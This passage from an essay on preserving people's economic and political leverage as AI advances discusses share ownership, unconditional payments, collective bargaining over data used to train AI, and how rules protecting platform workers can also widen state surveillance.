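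People might also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and much of the country's industry ended up with a small group of wealthy owners. A rule against selling would prevent this, but someone would then have to manage the shares. If a single fund voted on behalf of everyone, whoever controlled the fund would control the companies.

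Private property is not completely safe from politics either. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 250 accounts connected with truckers' protests against covid rules, without needing a court order for each account. In 2024, long after the protests had ended, a federal judge ruled that invoking those powers had been unreasonable.

Shares and unconditional payments are much better for dissent than benefits an official can suspend. Payments would be quicker to introduce, but individual ownership would be harder to reverse with a single budget vote. Neither would fully restore the leverage people lose when employers no longer need them. A guaranteed income could let the workers at the bottling plant strike for longer, but the plant would keep running if machines did all the work. Shareholders can at least vote against a company's managers,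 although millions of people with a few shares each would find it hard to coordinate.

### Bargaining over data

Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose that people bargain together, through organisations they trust, over the information they produce and AI companies need. This would give people something else to withhold. The information includes news, research, art and records of how people use the companies' products. Copying it costs almost nothing, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero, and most of the gains go to whoever can collect and process it on a large scale.

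Suppose 10,000 journalists let one organisation negotiate for them. It could refuse to license their archives unless an AI company paid them, reported how it used the articles, and agreed not to use them for certain purposes. Such a deal could limit surveillance as well as share out money. If a single journalist made the same demands, the company would probably refuse, because it could do without her articles.

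In the United States, such a group might break the laws against price-fixing, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to create exemptions. A government could then weaken the scheme by withdrawing its exemption. The law also has to let people withhold their work. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The piracy gave the writers who sued much more leverage than the training did.

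AI companies may also need people's data less over time, because they already have enormous collections, can train models on text written by other models, and can buy data from people who stay out of the group. New information that only people can supply, such as war reporting or experimental results, would be harder to replace, so journalists and scientists would probably do better than people who write ordinary posts.

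Most people would receive little money. In 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit had about 73 million daily users, so even if it had passed on all the money, each would have received less than a dollar a year. The bargaining organisation could also become a gatekeeper, with a large store of members' data that a government could demand. Higher prices for data could also favour the largest AI companies, because they could afford licences that small companies and open-weight developers could not.

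Vincent and colleagues think regulation alone will not be enough, partly because AI companies have political influence and partly because rules are hard to coordinate between countries. But their proposal also needs governments to change the law, so it is better seen as an addition to regulation. The proposal is still mostly a plan, and there is little evidence yet on whether large groups would stay united against an AI company.

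### When rules for companies give the state more power

To protect platform workers, a government has to collect information about them. The Platform Work Directive requires companies to declare employees' work to the authorities and to report what work people do and their employment status. This information helps inspectors find companies that break the rules and helps governments collect taxes and social contributions. The Commission estimated that the reforms could bring in up to €4 billion a year. But a government could also use the records to find out who depends on which platform and then pressure the company, as the Russian state appears to have done with other employers.

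The police make a similar case for cameras. Supporters point out that cameras are cheap and catch people who endanger others. "They’re always around, even when a cop isn’t," the Cleveland columnist Ted Diadiun wrote in 2026. Techdirt's *4th amendment* quotes the passage to criticise it. A person whose child was hit by a speeding driver may reasonably care more about catching such drivers than about the risk that a future government will misuse the footage. Deleting most recordings after a few days would keep much of the benefit, since the police usually learn about a crash quickly, and would leave a later government much less to search.

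Dividing information among several bodies can also help, but it has risks. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems controlled by the executive, especially in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. In fragmented systems, responsibility was spread so widely that it was hard to hold anyone to account. The Dutch case against Uber avoided both problems to some extent. A human rights group collected the drivers' complaints, the French regulator passed them to the Dutch one, and Uber can now challenge the fine in court. The process was slow, but it did not need a minister's approval, and the drivers did not have to persuade Uber to investigate itself.
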